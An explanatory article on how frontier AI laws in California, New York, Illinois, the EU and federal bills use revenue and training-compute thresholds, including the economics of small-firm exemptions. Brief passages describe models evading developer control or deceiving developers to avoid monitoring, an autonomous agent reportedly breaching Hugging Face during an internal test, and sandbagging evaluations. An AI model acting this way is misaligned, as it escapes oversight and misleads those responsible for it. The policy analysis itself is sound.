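# Revenue thresholds in frontier AI regulation

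## Which developers current frontier AI laws cover

In AI law, a revenue threshold is the annual revenue above which an AI developer takes on legal duties. California, New York and Illinois have each set one at $500 million in their statutes on the most powerful AI models. These laws apply only to companies that train a model using more than a set amount of computation, and revenue then determines how many duties a company has. The European Union regulates similar models but has no revenue test for its heaviest duties. Bills before the US Congress combine revenue with research spending or training cost.

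Frontier AI laws concern general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots and coding assistants. The statutes use the term "foundation model" for a model that is trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to many different tasks. The state laws classify a foundation model as a frontier model once its training has taken more than 10^26 operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers. Engineers call an operation on numbers with a decimal part a floating-point operation, or FLOP. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters or weights, so that its outputs fit the training data better. Training compute is the total number of operations this takes, and a compute threshold is the amount above which duties apply.

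A common rule of thumb estimates a language model's training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, only those parameters are counted. Training a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens would therefore take 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or about 1.02 × 10^26 operations, just over the states' threshold. A processor that carried out 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to do this, and 30,000 such processors would need less than six weeks. Only organisations with access to very large data centers can train models at this scale, which is much of the reason legislators use compute, which is easy to measure, as a proxy for risk.

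Frontier AI laws address rare and very large harms. New York's *Section 1420* (New York State Senate, 2026) defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will play a significant part in a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than fifty people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, committing an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, or evading the control of its developer or user. California and Illinois use nearly the same words. Other laws deal with biased hiring software and defamatory chatbots.

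### California's two tests

California legislated first, with the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), which enacts the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, and the act took effect on 1 January 2026. Most of it went into the Business and Professions Code, and the protections for employees went into the Labor Code, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

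The first test is compute. Anyone who has trained a frontier model, or started to train one, is a frontier developer, so a company can acquire the status months before it has anything to sell. The compute count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training on narrower data), reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good outputs) or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. A developer therefore cannot stay under the threshold by splitting training into stages. The wording is less clear about a company that takes another firm's frontier model and trains it a little further. If the original run counts toward that company's total, a small business could become a frontier developer by doing a modest amount of fine-tuning.

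A frontier developer is a *large* frontier developer if it and its affiliates had combined gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. An affiliate is any person that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it, directly or through intermediaries. Legislators chose the $500 million figure during drafting, and the statute contains no formula for it.

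Hypothetical companies show how the tests combine. A bank with $50 billion in revenue that only buys access to other firms' models is outside the act, because it has not trained a model. A start-up that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations in 2026, after earning $300 million in 2025, is a frontier developer but not a large one. If it earns $900 million in 2026, it becomes a large frontier developer at the start of 2027. A laboratory with no revenue, owned by a retailer with $10 billion in revenue, is a large frontier developer from the day it starts its first qualifying training run.

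The difference in status matters a good deal, because most of the act's safety content falls on the large developers.

| Duty under SB 53 | Frontier developer below the revenue threshold | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model | Yes: website, contact route, release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions | Yes, with summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the part outside evaluators played |
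| Report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Yes, within 15 days | Yes, within 15 days |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes, and none about compliance with its own framework |
| Protect employees who report dangers | Yes | Yes |
| Write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework | No | Yes, with a review every year |
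| Send the state summaries of risk assessments on internal use of models | No | Yes, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets and gives the state in writing |
| Run an anonymous internal reporting channel | No | Yes, with monthly updates to the person who reported |
| Civil penalty | None in the act's penalty clause | Up to $1 million per violation |

The central document is the frontier AI framework, in which a large developer describes how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does if so, how it protects the model's weights from theft, and who inside the company is responsible. The thresholds it sets are usually capability thresholds, meaning levels of tested ability (such as helping to build a weapon) that trigger further precautions. A smaller frontier developer doesn't need a framework, and none of the seven items the act requires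 in its transparency report concerns safety testing.

Incident reporting is less demanding for small developers than it looks. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. The term also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, and a model deceiving its own developer to evade monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. If a small laboratory's weights leaked and no one was injured, it would have nothing to report under the theft clause.

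The Attorney General can seek the act's civil penalty only from a large frontier developer, which may be the most important distinction in the table (last row). A developer with revenue below $500 million that files no transparency report breaks the law but faces no fine under that clause. Employees who suffer retaliation can sue under the Labor Code, whatever the company's size. In practice, then, the revenue threshold separates developers the state can fine from those it mostly cannot, in addition to determining which developers have heavier duties.

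### New York and Illinois

New York adopted the same cut-offs as California after first passing a different test. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing costs to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026). Before that text took effect, an amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced it with an article closely modelled on California's, which uses a test of company revenue instead of training cost.

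The Illinois General Assembly followed with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Its definitions of frontier model and large frontier developer match New York's almost word for word. One small difference is that New York defines a frontier developer as someone who "has trained" a frontier model, while Illinois defines it as someone who "trains" one. No court has yet had to decide whether the Illinois law would still cover a company that trained one such model years ago and then stopped.

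With the cut-offs the same, the three laws differ in what follows from crossing them.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports, all frontier developers | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower rules | Yes | None | Yes |
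| Registration and a share of the regulator's costs, large developers | No | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed every year |
| Annual independent audit, large developers | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum civil penalty, large developers | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The main addition in Illinois is a yearly audit. Starting in 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies if that is later, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor has access to unredacted documents and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's framework and transparency rules, including whether it follows its own framework. The act does not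 require the auditor to judge whether that framework is good enough to prevent a catastrophe. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

The revenue threshold also determines which frontier developers must register and pay for supervision. In New York, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement naming its owners and contact persons, and the Department of Financial Services divides the cost of administering the law among the large developers. Illinois has a similar arrangement, run by its emergency management agency. Both states also publish a list of the companies that have filed, so outsiders will be able to see which developers regard themselves as large. Both laws set a daily fine of $1,000 for failing to file, but they apply it to a person who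 operates a "large frontier model", a term that neither statute defines. It probably means a frontier model of a large frontier developer.

Only New York exempts university research. Its act excludes accredited colleges in the state to the extent that they do academic research on AI models, as well as Empire AI, the state's public computing consortium. The exemption matters because the revenue test applies to any "person", which includes all kinds of non-governmental organisations. A private university with a hospital and a large endowment can take in more than $500 million a year. If one in California or Illinois trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, it would apparently count as a large frontier developer.

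### The European Union's compute test

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, has covered general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. It differs from the American laws in which developers have basic duties and which have heavier ones. Every company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market must prepare technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. Heavier duties apply to models "with systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the figure in the state laws.

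The provider of such a model must evaluate it, including by deliberate attempts to make it misbehave, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and tampering. Systemic risk is broader than catastrophic risk in the American statutes. It includes large-scale effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and has no minimum number of casualties.

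The EU AI Act imposes these duties regardless of a developer's revenue. A start-up with no sales that trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations and offers it in Europe has to meet the same requirements as Google. The same start-up would not count as a frontier developer under California's law. The EU act's preamble calls for simpler ways for small and medium-sized companies to comply. Revenue does affect the maximum fine, which is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

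The state laws use 10^26 as a fixed cutoff in a definition, while the EU presumes that a model above 10^25 poses systemic risk. The provider of such a model must notify the European Commission within two weeks but may argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission may also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

### Coverage tests in the federal bills

Congress has passed no law of this kind. The most developed proposal is H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations for frontier developers but has two higher tiers where the states have one. To count as a large frontier developer, a company and its affiliates must have had gross revenues above $50 million and spent at least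 $1 billion on AI development over the preceding 36 months. For a very large frontier developer, both conditions also apply, but the figures are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

The $50 million threshold over three years works out to less than $17 million a year, so for most laboratories the spending test will decide whether they count as large. The bill counts money that a company pays or incurs for developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing or evaluating AI, regardless of how the company accounts for it. The list does not include running finished models for customers. The 36-month window moves forward on the first day of every month, so a company can enter or leave a tier at any time of year, whereas the states check once, based on the previous calendar year.

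The federal and state tests each cover some developers that the other misses. A well-funded research laboratory that has spent $1.2 billion on AI development in three years and earned $60 million, all of it last year, would be large under the federal bill but not under the state laws. An established business with a sizeable AI division would be large under the three state laws but not under the bill if it earned $600 million last year but spent only $800 million on AI development over three years.

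The state laws' definitions of "affiliate" cover control "directly or indirectly", while the bill as introduced covers an entity that controls another "through an intermediary". On a literal reading of the bill, a parent that directly owns all of its AI subsidiary would not count. This is probably a drafting error, but the revenue and spending totals both depend on the definition.

The bill's duties accumulate from tier to tier. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), every frontier developer would publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents. Large developers would also publish a framework, register and undergo an annual compliance audit. Very large developers would also have to retain a federally licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether their precautions are adequate, which goes beyond the compliance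 check in Illinois. Even the smallest tier would face stricter rules than under state laws. Theft of weights or loss of control would count as a critical safety incident even if it caused no death or injury, and the Secretary of Commerce could order any frontier developer, whatever its revenue, to suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers a system only if the computing for its training would cost more than $100 million at US cloud rates and the company that offers it to outsiders took in at least $500 million from it during the previous year. The states also use a $500 million threshold, but they count the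 revenue of a whole corporate group, while this bill counts only revenue from the system itself. A new system would have no prior-year revenue and might be exempt for its first year, depending on whether a new version counts as a new system. The bill would also exclude systems that a company uses only internally. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent had breached the AI platform Hugging Face during an internal test. OpenAI had not released the model involved.

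The FRONTIER Act bears most directly on the states' $500 million threshold, because the version introduced in July would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for incident reporting, outside auditing or transparency about catastrophic risk. Trahan's summary names the California, New York and Illinois statutes as examples of laws the clause targets. On 19 November 2026 she released a new outline that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one. The full revised text had not appeared ten days later, when Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported on the bill.

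## Why a law would exempt smaller developers

At the start of July 2025, California's SB 53 had no revenue test and applied to anyone who had trained a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. Later that month, the Assembly's privacy committee added a threshold of $100 million in annual revenue, a figure the AI developer Anthropic had used in a transparency proposal a few days earlier. Legislative committee staff wrote that the new test would avoid overburdening smaller startups. By September, the threshold was $500 million.

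The committee also had a technical reason. The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, an expert panel convened by Governor Newsom, concluded in June 2025 that training compute may work best as a low-cost first filter. Committee staff offered revenue as a second filter. But the panel had also cautioned against generic thresholds based on a developer's size, and three trade associations quoted that passage against the bill in a letter to the California Legislature. The panel's report supports combining compute with another test, but not with a revenue test.

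Smaller startups may not have needed the protection. The July draft included a finding that a threshold of 10^26 operations captures only "highly resourced developers" that spend hundreds of millions of dollars, but the committee's amendments appear to have deleted that finding. The bill's sponsors told the committee that a compute test alone would put no burden on smaller companies. If they were right, the revenue test mostly exempts companies that can already pay for an enormous training run.

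### Fixed compliance costs

The usual case for exempting small businesses rests on economies of scale in compliance. A developer has to write one safety framework whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. Bradford's *Does Size Matter?* (2004), an economic analysis of exemptions in many areas of regulation, cites numerous empirical studies that found such economies. Bradford also argues that the benefits of regulating a firm generally grow in proportion to its size. If so, applying a rule to a small firm would cost nearly as much as applying it to a large one and achieve much less.

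If compliance costs every firm the same amount, the case for exempting smaller firms depends on whether the law's benefits grow with a firm's revenue. Suppose compliance costs a firm F dollars each year, and the law prevents b dollars of harm for every dollar of the firm's revenue. The law is then worth applying only to firms with revenue above F/b, which is $500 million if F is $5 million and b is one cent. If the law instead prevents the same amount of harm, B, at every firm that trains a frontier model, revenue doesn't matter. The law is worth applying to all of these firms if B is greater than F and to none of them if it is smaller. For example, a $5 million cost would pay for itself if it cut the yearly chance of a $1 billion catastrophe by half a percentage point, whether the firm earned $50 million or $50 billion.

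There is little evidence on the size of F, and there appears to be no published estimate for SB 53. The nearest figures are for a federal rule that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed under President Biden. It would have required developers of advanced models and owners of large computing clusters to report to the bureau every quarter. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) reports that the bureau expected the rule to take 5,000 hours of work a year across at most 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. At the $100.61 an hour that a California impact assessment used for lawyers, that is about $33,500 per company. Trade groups called the bureau's estimate far too low. One executive, who runs a cryptocurrency payments company and not an AI laboratory, put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year.

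None of these numbers is very reliable. Rinehart points to a 2018 review by the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of Congress, which found one federal paperwork estimate too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours. SB 53 also requires different work from large developers, including a published framework and an anonymous reporting channel. The table therefore shows the highest published guess and, for illustration, an assumed cost of $5 million, about six times as much.

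| Compliance cost as a share of | At $815,500 a year | At $5 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million in revenue | 1.6% | 10% |
| $500 million in revenue | 0.16% | 1% |
| $10 billion in revenue | 0.008% | 0.05% |
| One $140 million training run | 0.6% | 3.6% |

The top three rows show the burden falling more heavily on small firms, consistent with the standard argument. The last row shows why that matters less here than in most industries. A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second needs about 69 million hours to perform 10^26 operations, which costs about $140 million at $2 an hour. A newer chip that sustains 10^15 operations a second, at an assumed $4 an hour, would reduce the cost to about $110 million. A company with $50 million in annual revenue that pays for such a run spends two or three times that revenue, mostly with investors' money. Its revenue is therefore a poor guide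 to what it can afford, and it can probably pay for compliance too.

The fixed-cost argument is stronger in two situations. The first is when a business fine-tunes another firm's frontier model. It is unsettled whether this makes the business a frontier developer. If it does, the business could become one after spending a few thousand dollars, and the revenue test would spare it the heavier duties. The second is when computing gets cheaper. If the price of compute fell by 30 percent a year, the $140 million run would cost about $24 million after five years, and $5 million in compliance would add a fifth to the cost.

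### Kaplow's theory of exemptions

Even where compliance is expensive, an exemption may do more harm than good. *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions* (Kaplow, 2017) uses a mathematical model to work out when it does. Firms in the model sell a product at a fixed price and differ in how efficiently they make it. Each unit causes outsiders harm of h_N if the firm is unregulated and a smaller amount, h_R, if it is regulated. Regulated firms pay a fixed compliance cost plus a cost per unit. A firm is exempt if it produces no more than q_E units. Because the price is fixed, this limit on output is equivalent to a limit on revenue.

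Firms then fall into three groups. The most efficient ones produce well above the limit, q_E, and comply. Some less efficient ones hold their output at exactly q_E to stay exempt, and the rest would have produced less than q_E anyway.

Raising the limit slightly has two effects on social welfare, which in the model is profits minus harm to outsiders. First, some regulated firms now find it worthwhile to shrink to q_E to escape regulation, which changes the harm each causes from h_R × q_R to h_N × q_E, where q_R is the firm's output under regulation. Suppose a firm shrinks from 100 units to 60. If a regulated unit causes $1 of harm and an unregulated unit $3, total harm rises from $100 to $180. If an unregulated unit causes only $1.50 of harm, the total falls to $90, and society gains because the firm became smaller. Second, firms already holding their output at the limit expand, and each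 extra unit adds some profit and h_N of harm.

Compliance costs appear in neither effect because a firm on the verge of shrinking to qualify for the exemption earns the same profit whether it shrinks or not. What it would save on compliance equals the profit it would lose by selling less. The costs matter only indirectly, by determining which firm is on the verge. Kaplow concludes that higher compliance costs don't necessarily justify a higher exemption, and that the best exemption can be zero however high the costs are. This happens when unregulated output is very harmful and regulation removes most of the harm.

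The model assumes that harm rises with output, so a firm that shrinks to escape regulation at least does less damage in total. This assumption favors exemptions too much for frontier AI, where the risk of catastrophe may not fall when sales do. A thief could steal the weights of a model that has never earned anything, and a developer could lose control of a model it uses only internally. A revenue-based exemption would then release a firm from regulation without the offsetting reduction in harm from lower output. On the other hand, a law that mainly requires disclosure may reduce harm only slightly, so that h_N and h_R are nearly equal. Exempting a developer would then sacrifice little protection, but applying the law to other developers would also achieve little.

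Kaplow also mentions that fines and lawsuits deter small firms less, because a firm cannot pay out more than it has. Economists usually treat this as a reason to regulate in advance rather than rely on courts afterwards, yet exemptions often exclude the firms for which this reason is strongest. A laboratory with few assets could not compensate the victims of a $1 billion catastrophe, and if its revenue is below $500 million, it doesn't face SB 53's civil penalty either.

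Kaplow's model leaves out two common arguments for exemptions. He sets competition policy aside, and he assumes that regulators either have no administrative costs or recover them from the firms they regulate.

### Competition and entry

Incumbents may find a safety law easier to comply with than newcomers do. In its letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic told the California Legislature that the bill would formalize practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed. A newcomer would have to write a safety policy and hire staff to maintain it, while an incumbent that already has both would have little new to do. Neil Chilson, a lawyer who writes about technology policy, accepts in *More on SB 53* (2025), a post in his newsletter Out of Control, that exempting smaller firms arguably keeps the law from protecting incumbents and could encourage new companies to attempt very large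 training runs. He still thinks the bill's costs exceed its benefits for companies of every size.

More competition could reduce some risks. Committee staff observed that a few large companies dominate the market for frontier models because development is expensive, and that a flaw in one widely used model could disrupt hospitals and banks at the same time. A law that drove out smaller developers would make that problem worse.

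But a company that can raise $140 million for computing is unlikely to stay out of the market over a compliance bill of a few million, and the bill may well be less than one million. The exemption also has drawbacks for competition. Chilson notes that economists generally dislike such thresholds because they put different costs on firms doing the same thing, can slow the growth of firms near the cut-off, and can favour large buyers who outsource the regulated work to exempt suppliers. Kaplow cites a study by Randy Becker and Vernon Henderson that suggests air pollution worsened in parts of the United States as production moved to small new plants that inspectors rarely visited.

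In its letter, Anthropic endorsed the exemption but also warned that without a law, laboratories could face growing pressure to cut back their safety and disclosure programs to compete. That warning also applies to exempt developers. A developer with $400 million in revenue competes for many of the same customers as one with $600 million, and the exemption leaves it free to make those cuts.

The argument that exemptions help new companies enter the market is stronger where compliance is expensive. California's SB 53 passed without the audit requirement in an earlier version, so a newcomer that crossed its threshold would mostly have to write documents. Illinois requires yearly audits, so an exemption there saves a growing company considerably more.

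### Scarce regulators and the reach of large firms

Regulators with few AI specialists have to choose which companies to examine. In many fields, a size exemption is the only practical way to choose. California's privacy law, for example, covers 52,326 businesses, according to the state impact assessment that Rinehart discusses, and no agency could examine them all closely.

A compute threshold already keeps the number of regulated frontier AI developers small. If 15 developers each sent California a summary of their internal risk assessments every three months, the state would receive 60 a year. That number is manageable, although an emergency office used to wildfires and earthquakes may lack the technical knowledge to judge the summaries. Reason Foundation, in *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, worries that companies will file them even when nothing has changed and that the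 routine paperwork will obscure signs of real danger. This is a reason to ask for fewer and better reports, but exempting developers by revenue is a crude way to get them. Funding is even less of an obstacle, since New York and Illinois already charge large developers for supervision and could charge smaller ones a reduced fee.

Another reason to concentrate on large firms is that more people use their products. Suppose one user in a million would seek a model's help with a mass-casualty attack. A service with 100 million users would have about 100 such users, while one with 100,000 would most likely have none. For this kind of reason, the EU's AI Act includes the number of registered business users among its criteria for classifying a model as a systemic risk.

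The example assumes that attackers choose a service the way everyone else does. Someone planning an attack has good reason to look for the model with the weakest safeguards, so an exempt developer could attract far more than its share of attackers. Kaplow describes the same pattern in other industries, where exemptions shift harmful activity toward exempt firms. A developer's reach also matters little to the risk that its model's weights are stolen or that it loses control of the model during internal use. Revenue is a poor measure of reach, since a developer can give a model away to millions of people and earn nothing.

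### Getting a bill passed

Politics explains the $500 million threshold better than any cost estimate. Between July and September 2025, Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, narrowed the bill in 13 ways that committee staff attributed to "opposition concerns". One change raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Others removed the audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and took away the Attorney General's power to redefine which developers the law covers.

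Raising a threshold is an attractive concession for a bill's author because companies below the new figure have less reason to lobby against the bill, and supporters can assure undecided legislators that it won't hurt startups. Chilson thinks Wiener added the carve-out to build a coalition, not because of a principled judgment about risk.

The concession's effect is unclear. The committee had already approved SB 53 10–0 with the lower threshold. After the increase, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet still opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it further, arguing in part that it should focus on "model risk, not developer size". Staff cautioned, however, that some groups may not have had time to update their positions.

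Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, also spared small companies, by covering only models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. The legislature passed it in 2024, but Newsom vetoed it. The two bills differed much more in what they required. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of up to 10 percent of a model's computing cost for a first offence and 30 percent for later ones. *California's SB 53*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, traces how the second bill reduced these obligations, which satisfied some critics but not others. The lighter duties probably did more than the revenue test to get SB 53 signed, but Wiener made so many changes at once that nobody can separate their effects.

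### The objection that risk doesn't depend on revenue

Chilson's main criticism is that the exemption contradicts the law's purpose. If legislators are worried about what powerful models can do, he argues, the developer's revenue shouldn't matter: "A 10^26‑FLOP model doesn't become safer because a lean startup trained it." Chilson himself considers the risks small and doubts that SB 53 would reduce them much.

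Newsom had raised a related problem a year earlier in his veto message for SB 1047. He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be equally or more dangerous. He also faulted the bill for ignoring whether a system operates in a high-risk setting or makes critical decisions. His objection concerned small models, whereas Chilson's concerns small companies with large models. Both objections can be made against SB 53, which Newsom signed even though it kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and added a revenue test that leaves some of the largest models under lighter rules.

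The reason Anthropic gave the committee for exempting smaller companies was that they are less likely to develop powerful models. That is true of small companies in general, but the revenue test affects only those that have already trained, or started training, a model above the compute threshold.

SB 53 doesn't exempt smaller developers completely. Staff described the September version as placing stricter transparency duties on "better-resourced" developers while keeping every frontier developer under baseline rules. Through incident reports and whistleblower protection, the state should find out if something goes badly wrong at a small developer. It would learn little beforehand, since the baseline rules don't require developers to describe their safety testing.

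Defenders can also point to the gap between the leading models and the rest. The Working Group advised policymakers to focus on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people can already do with existing technology. A model well behind the best ones on the market may add very little. The legislature had this in mind when it wrote in the July findings of tracking the most advanced systems without burdening "smaller companies behind the frontier". The argument is sound for a small company that is behind, but it gives no reason to exempt one whose model is among the best in the world, and a revenue test treats both companies the same way.

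According to the findings, models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk, and new legislation may then be necessary. An earlier version of the bill would have required the Attorney General to alert the legislature if that happened, but would have barred the office from extending the law to those developers on its own. Chilson reads the finding as a near-admission that the exemption is provisional, and he advises companies that rely on it to plan for legislators to narrow or repeal it.

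## Why laws test training compute instead of capability

California, New York and Illinois define catastrophic risk by what a model might do, but their laws apply to a developer based on how much computation it used in training, whether or not its model can do anything dangerous. A direct test of dangerous abilities would fit the laws' purpose better, but its results come late, experts dispute them, and a developer can influence them.

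### Problems with a capability trigger

Evaluators measure a model's abilities mainly through benchmarks, which are standardized sets of problems that allow comparison between models, and red-teaming, in which specialists probe a model in depth for particular dangerous abilities. Either method can show that a model has an ability, but showing that it lacks one is much harder, because a small change in the wording of a request can change the answer a great deal. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), one of the original statements of the case for compute, adds that researchers disagree about what an adequate evaluation is, and cites three rival benchmarks for mathematics alone, a subject in which answers are right or wrong. There is far more room to disagree about how to test whether a model meaningfully helps someone make a pathogen.

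A developer also can't evaluate a model before it exists, and Heim and Koessler consider forecasts of capability too unreliable to replace testing. Some precautions have to start before a model can be tested. If a developer has to protect a model's weights only after testing, thieves may already have copied them during training. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), from Governor Newsom's expert panel, gives the example of rules on handling training data. A developer can hardly follow such rules if it learns only after release that they apply.

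A model's capabilities can also change after training ends. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that fine-tuning and other later enhancements can improve a model by as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. A model could be below a capability threshold at release and above it six months later, without a new large training run.

A bigger problem is that a capability test would give developers a reason to avoid finding dangerous abilities. If a law applied only to models that had shown such an ability in testing, a developer could stay outside it by not testing, testing carelessly, picking evaluations on which its model does badly, or training the model to do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, warn that limits on estimated risk could reward companies for producing artificially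 low estimates. The reward would be larger if the test decided whether the law applied at all, because a low result would free the company from every duty under it, perhaps including any duty to test again. Bommasani and colleagues, drawing on an earlier AI policy in New York, warn that a rule can fail through widespread non-compliance if companies alone determine whether it covers them.

A legislature could order developers to test their models' capabilities, preferably through an outside evaluator, but it would have to specify which developers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, has more than 3,700 models in its database, and thoroughly evaluating each one would spend most of the effort on models with little chance of causing a catastrophe. The law therefore needs an easier test first, to select the models worth evaluating.

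### Training compute as a first filter

The argument for compute rests on a chain of correlations. Models trained with more compute make smaller errors in predicting their data. Engineers call this error loss, and it falls regularly enough with compute that researchers describe the relationship with formulas known as scaling laws. Models with lower loss tend to have more abilities. More able models can do more damage if misused, and more people come to depend on them. Heim and Koessler accept that each of these correlations is imperfect. An ability can appear suddenly while loss falls smoothly, and the danger of any ability depends on how many people want to misuse it and how well society can defend itself. They call compute a very crude proxy for risk and defend it largely on practical grounds.

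The main practical advantage of testing training compute is that developers know roughly how much they will use before a run begins. The largest runs often use tens of thousands of chips, so companies plan them carefully and can estimate the total compute from the size of the model and the amount of training data. California's law can therefore cover a developer that has only begun a training run.

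Outsiders can partly check the compute figure too. A cloud company that rents out chips knows how many a customer used and for how long, and can report this without seeing the customer's code or data. Since chips rarely run at full speed, these records give only an upper limit on the compute used. A developer that trains in its own data center leaves no such record with anyone else, which weakens the check for some of the largest companies.

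Compute is also harder to manipulate than a test score. A developer can train a model to do badly on a chosen benchmark while keeping its other abilities, but cutting training compute and changing nothing else makes the model weaker. Training cost also rises with compute, so a high threshold exempts most small developers without a revenue test. Heim and Koessler estimate that a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $70 million and one of 10^25 about $7 million, using a rental price they call rather optimistic. The $140 million estimate given earlier assumes slower chips.

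Because training compute is a crude proxy, Heim and Koessler would use it only to select models for a closer look. A developer whose model crossed the threshold would have to notify the government, evaluate the model and take a few precautions, such as tighter security. The evaluations would then determine what else the developer had to do and which precautions it could drop as unnecessary.

Koessler and colleagues divide the work in the same way and add a third measure, estimated risk. Regulators in older industries routinely use risk limits. In American aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. AI has too little accident data to support a comparable figure. For now, Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use risk limits mainly to help set capability thresholds.

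| Measure | When a developer can know it | Main weakness | Use that Koessler and colleagues propose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training, as an estimate | Loose connection to risk | First filter for scrutiny and early precautions |
| Capability | During or after training | Disputed tests that developers can game | Main trigger for further safety measures, including a pause |
| Estimated risk | After studying the model, its likely users and its safeguards | Unreliable estimates | Ideal in principle; for now, one input to decisions and to capability thresholds |

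Like Heim and Koessler's design, the state laws first test training compute. Their second test is the developer's revenue, whereas Heim and Koessler would next evaluate the model. The laws address capability only after the revenue test, through large developers' frameworks, so a developer below the revenue threshold has no duty under California's act to find out whether its model is dangerous.

### Computation outside the count

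Heim and Koessler's data run to July 2024, two months before OpenAI released o1, an early reasoning model. A reasoning model writes out long chains of intermediate steps before it answers, which uses more computation on each question but often gives better answers. This computation happens when the model is run, a stage called inference, so it doesn't count toward a training threshold. A developer can therefore improve a model's results without moving closer to the threshold. Running a language model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a model with one trillion parameters would use about 2 × 10^17 operations to write 100,000 tokens of reasoning. Even if those operations counted, they would be only one part in 500 million of the states' threshold.

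Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argued that diminishing gains from larger pre-training runs could undermine most of the AI rules then in force or in draft. Those rules assume that progress comes from ever larger runs of pre-training, the first and usually the biggest stage of training. Caputo cited press reports that the newest large runs had disappointed the leading companies, and an estimate that the world holds about 300 trillion tokens of text, of which leading models already used around 15 trillion. If larger runs stopped producing better models, more companies could reach the frontier by other routes, and regulators could no longer find them by looking for the biggest runs.

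Other researchers disputed the premise, as Caputo acknowledged. Epoch AI's median projection, published four months later, is that the largest training runs will grow by a factor of 4.6 a year until 2030. But even if they do grow, a compute threshold has a problem, because a developer that trains with much less compute than the largest run can close part of the capability gap through reasoning.

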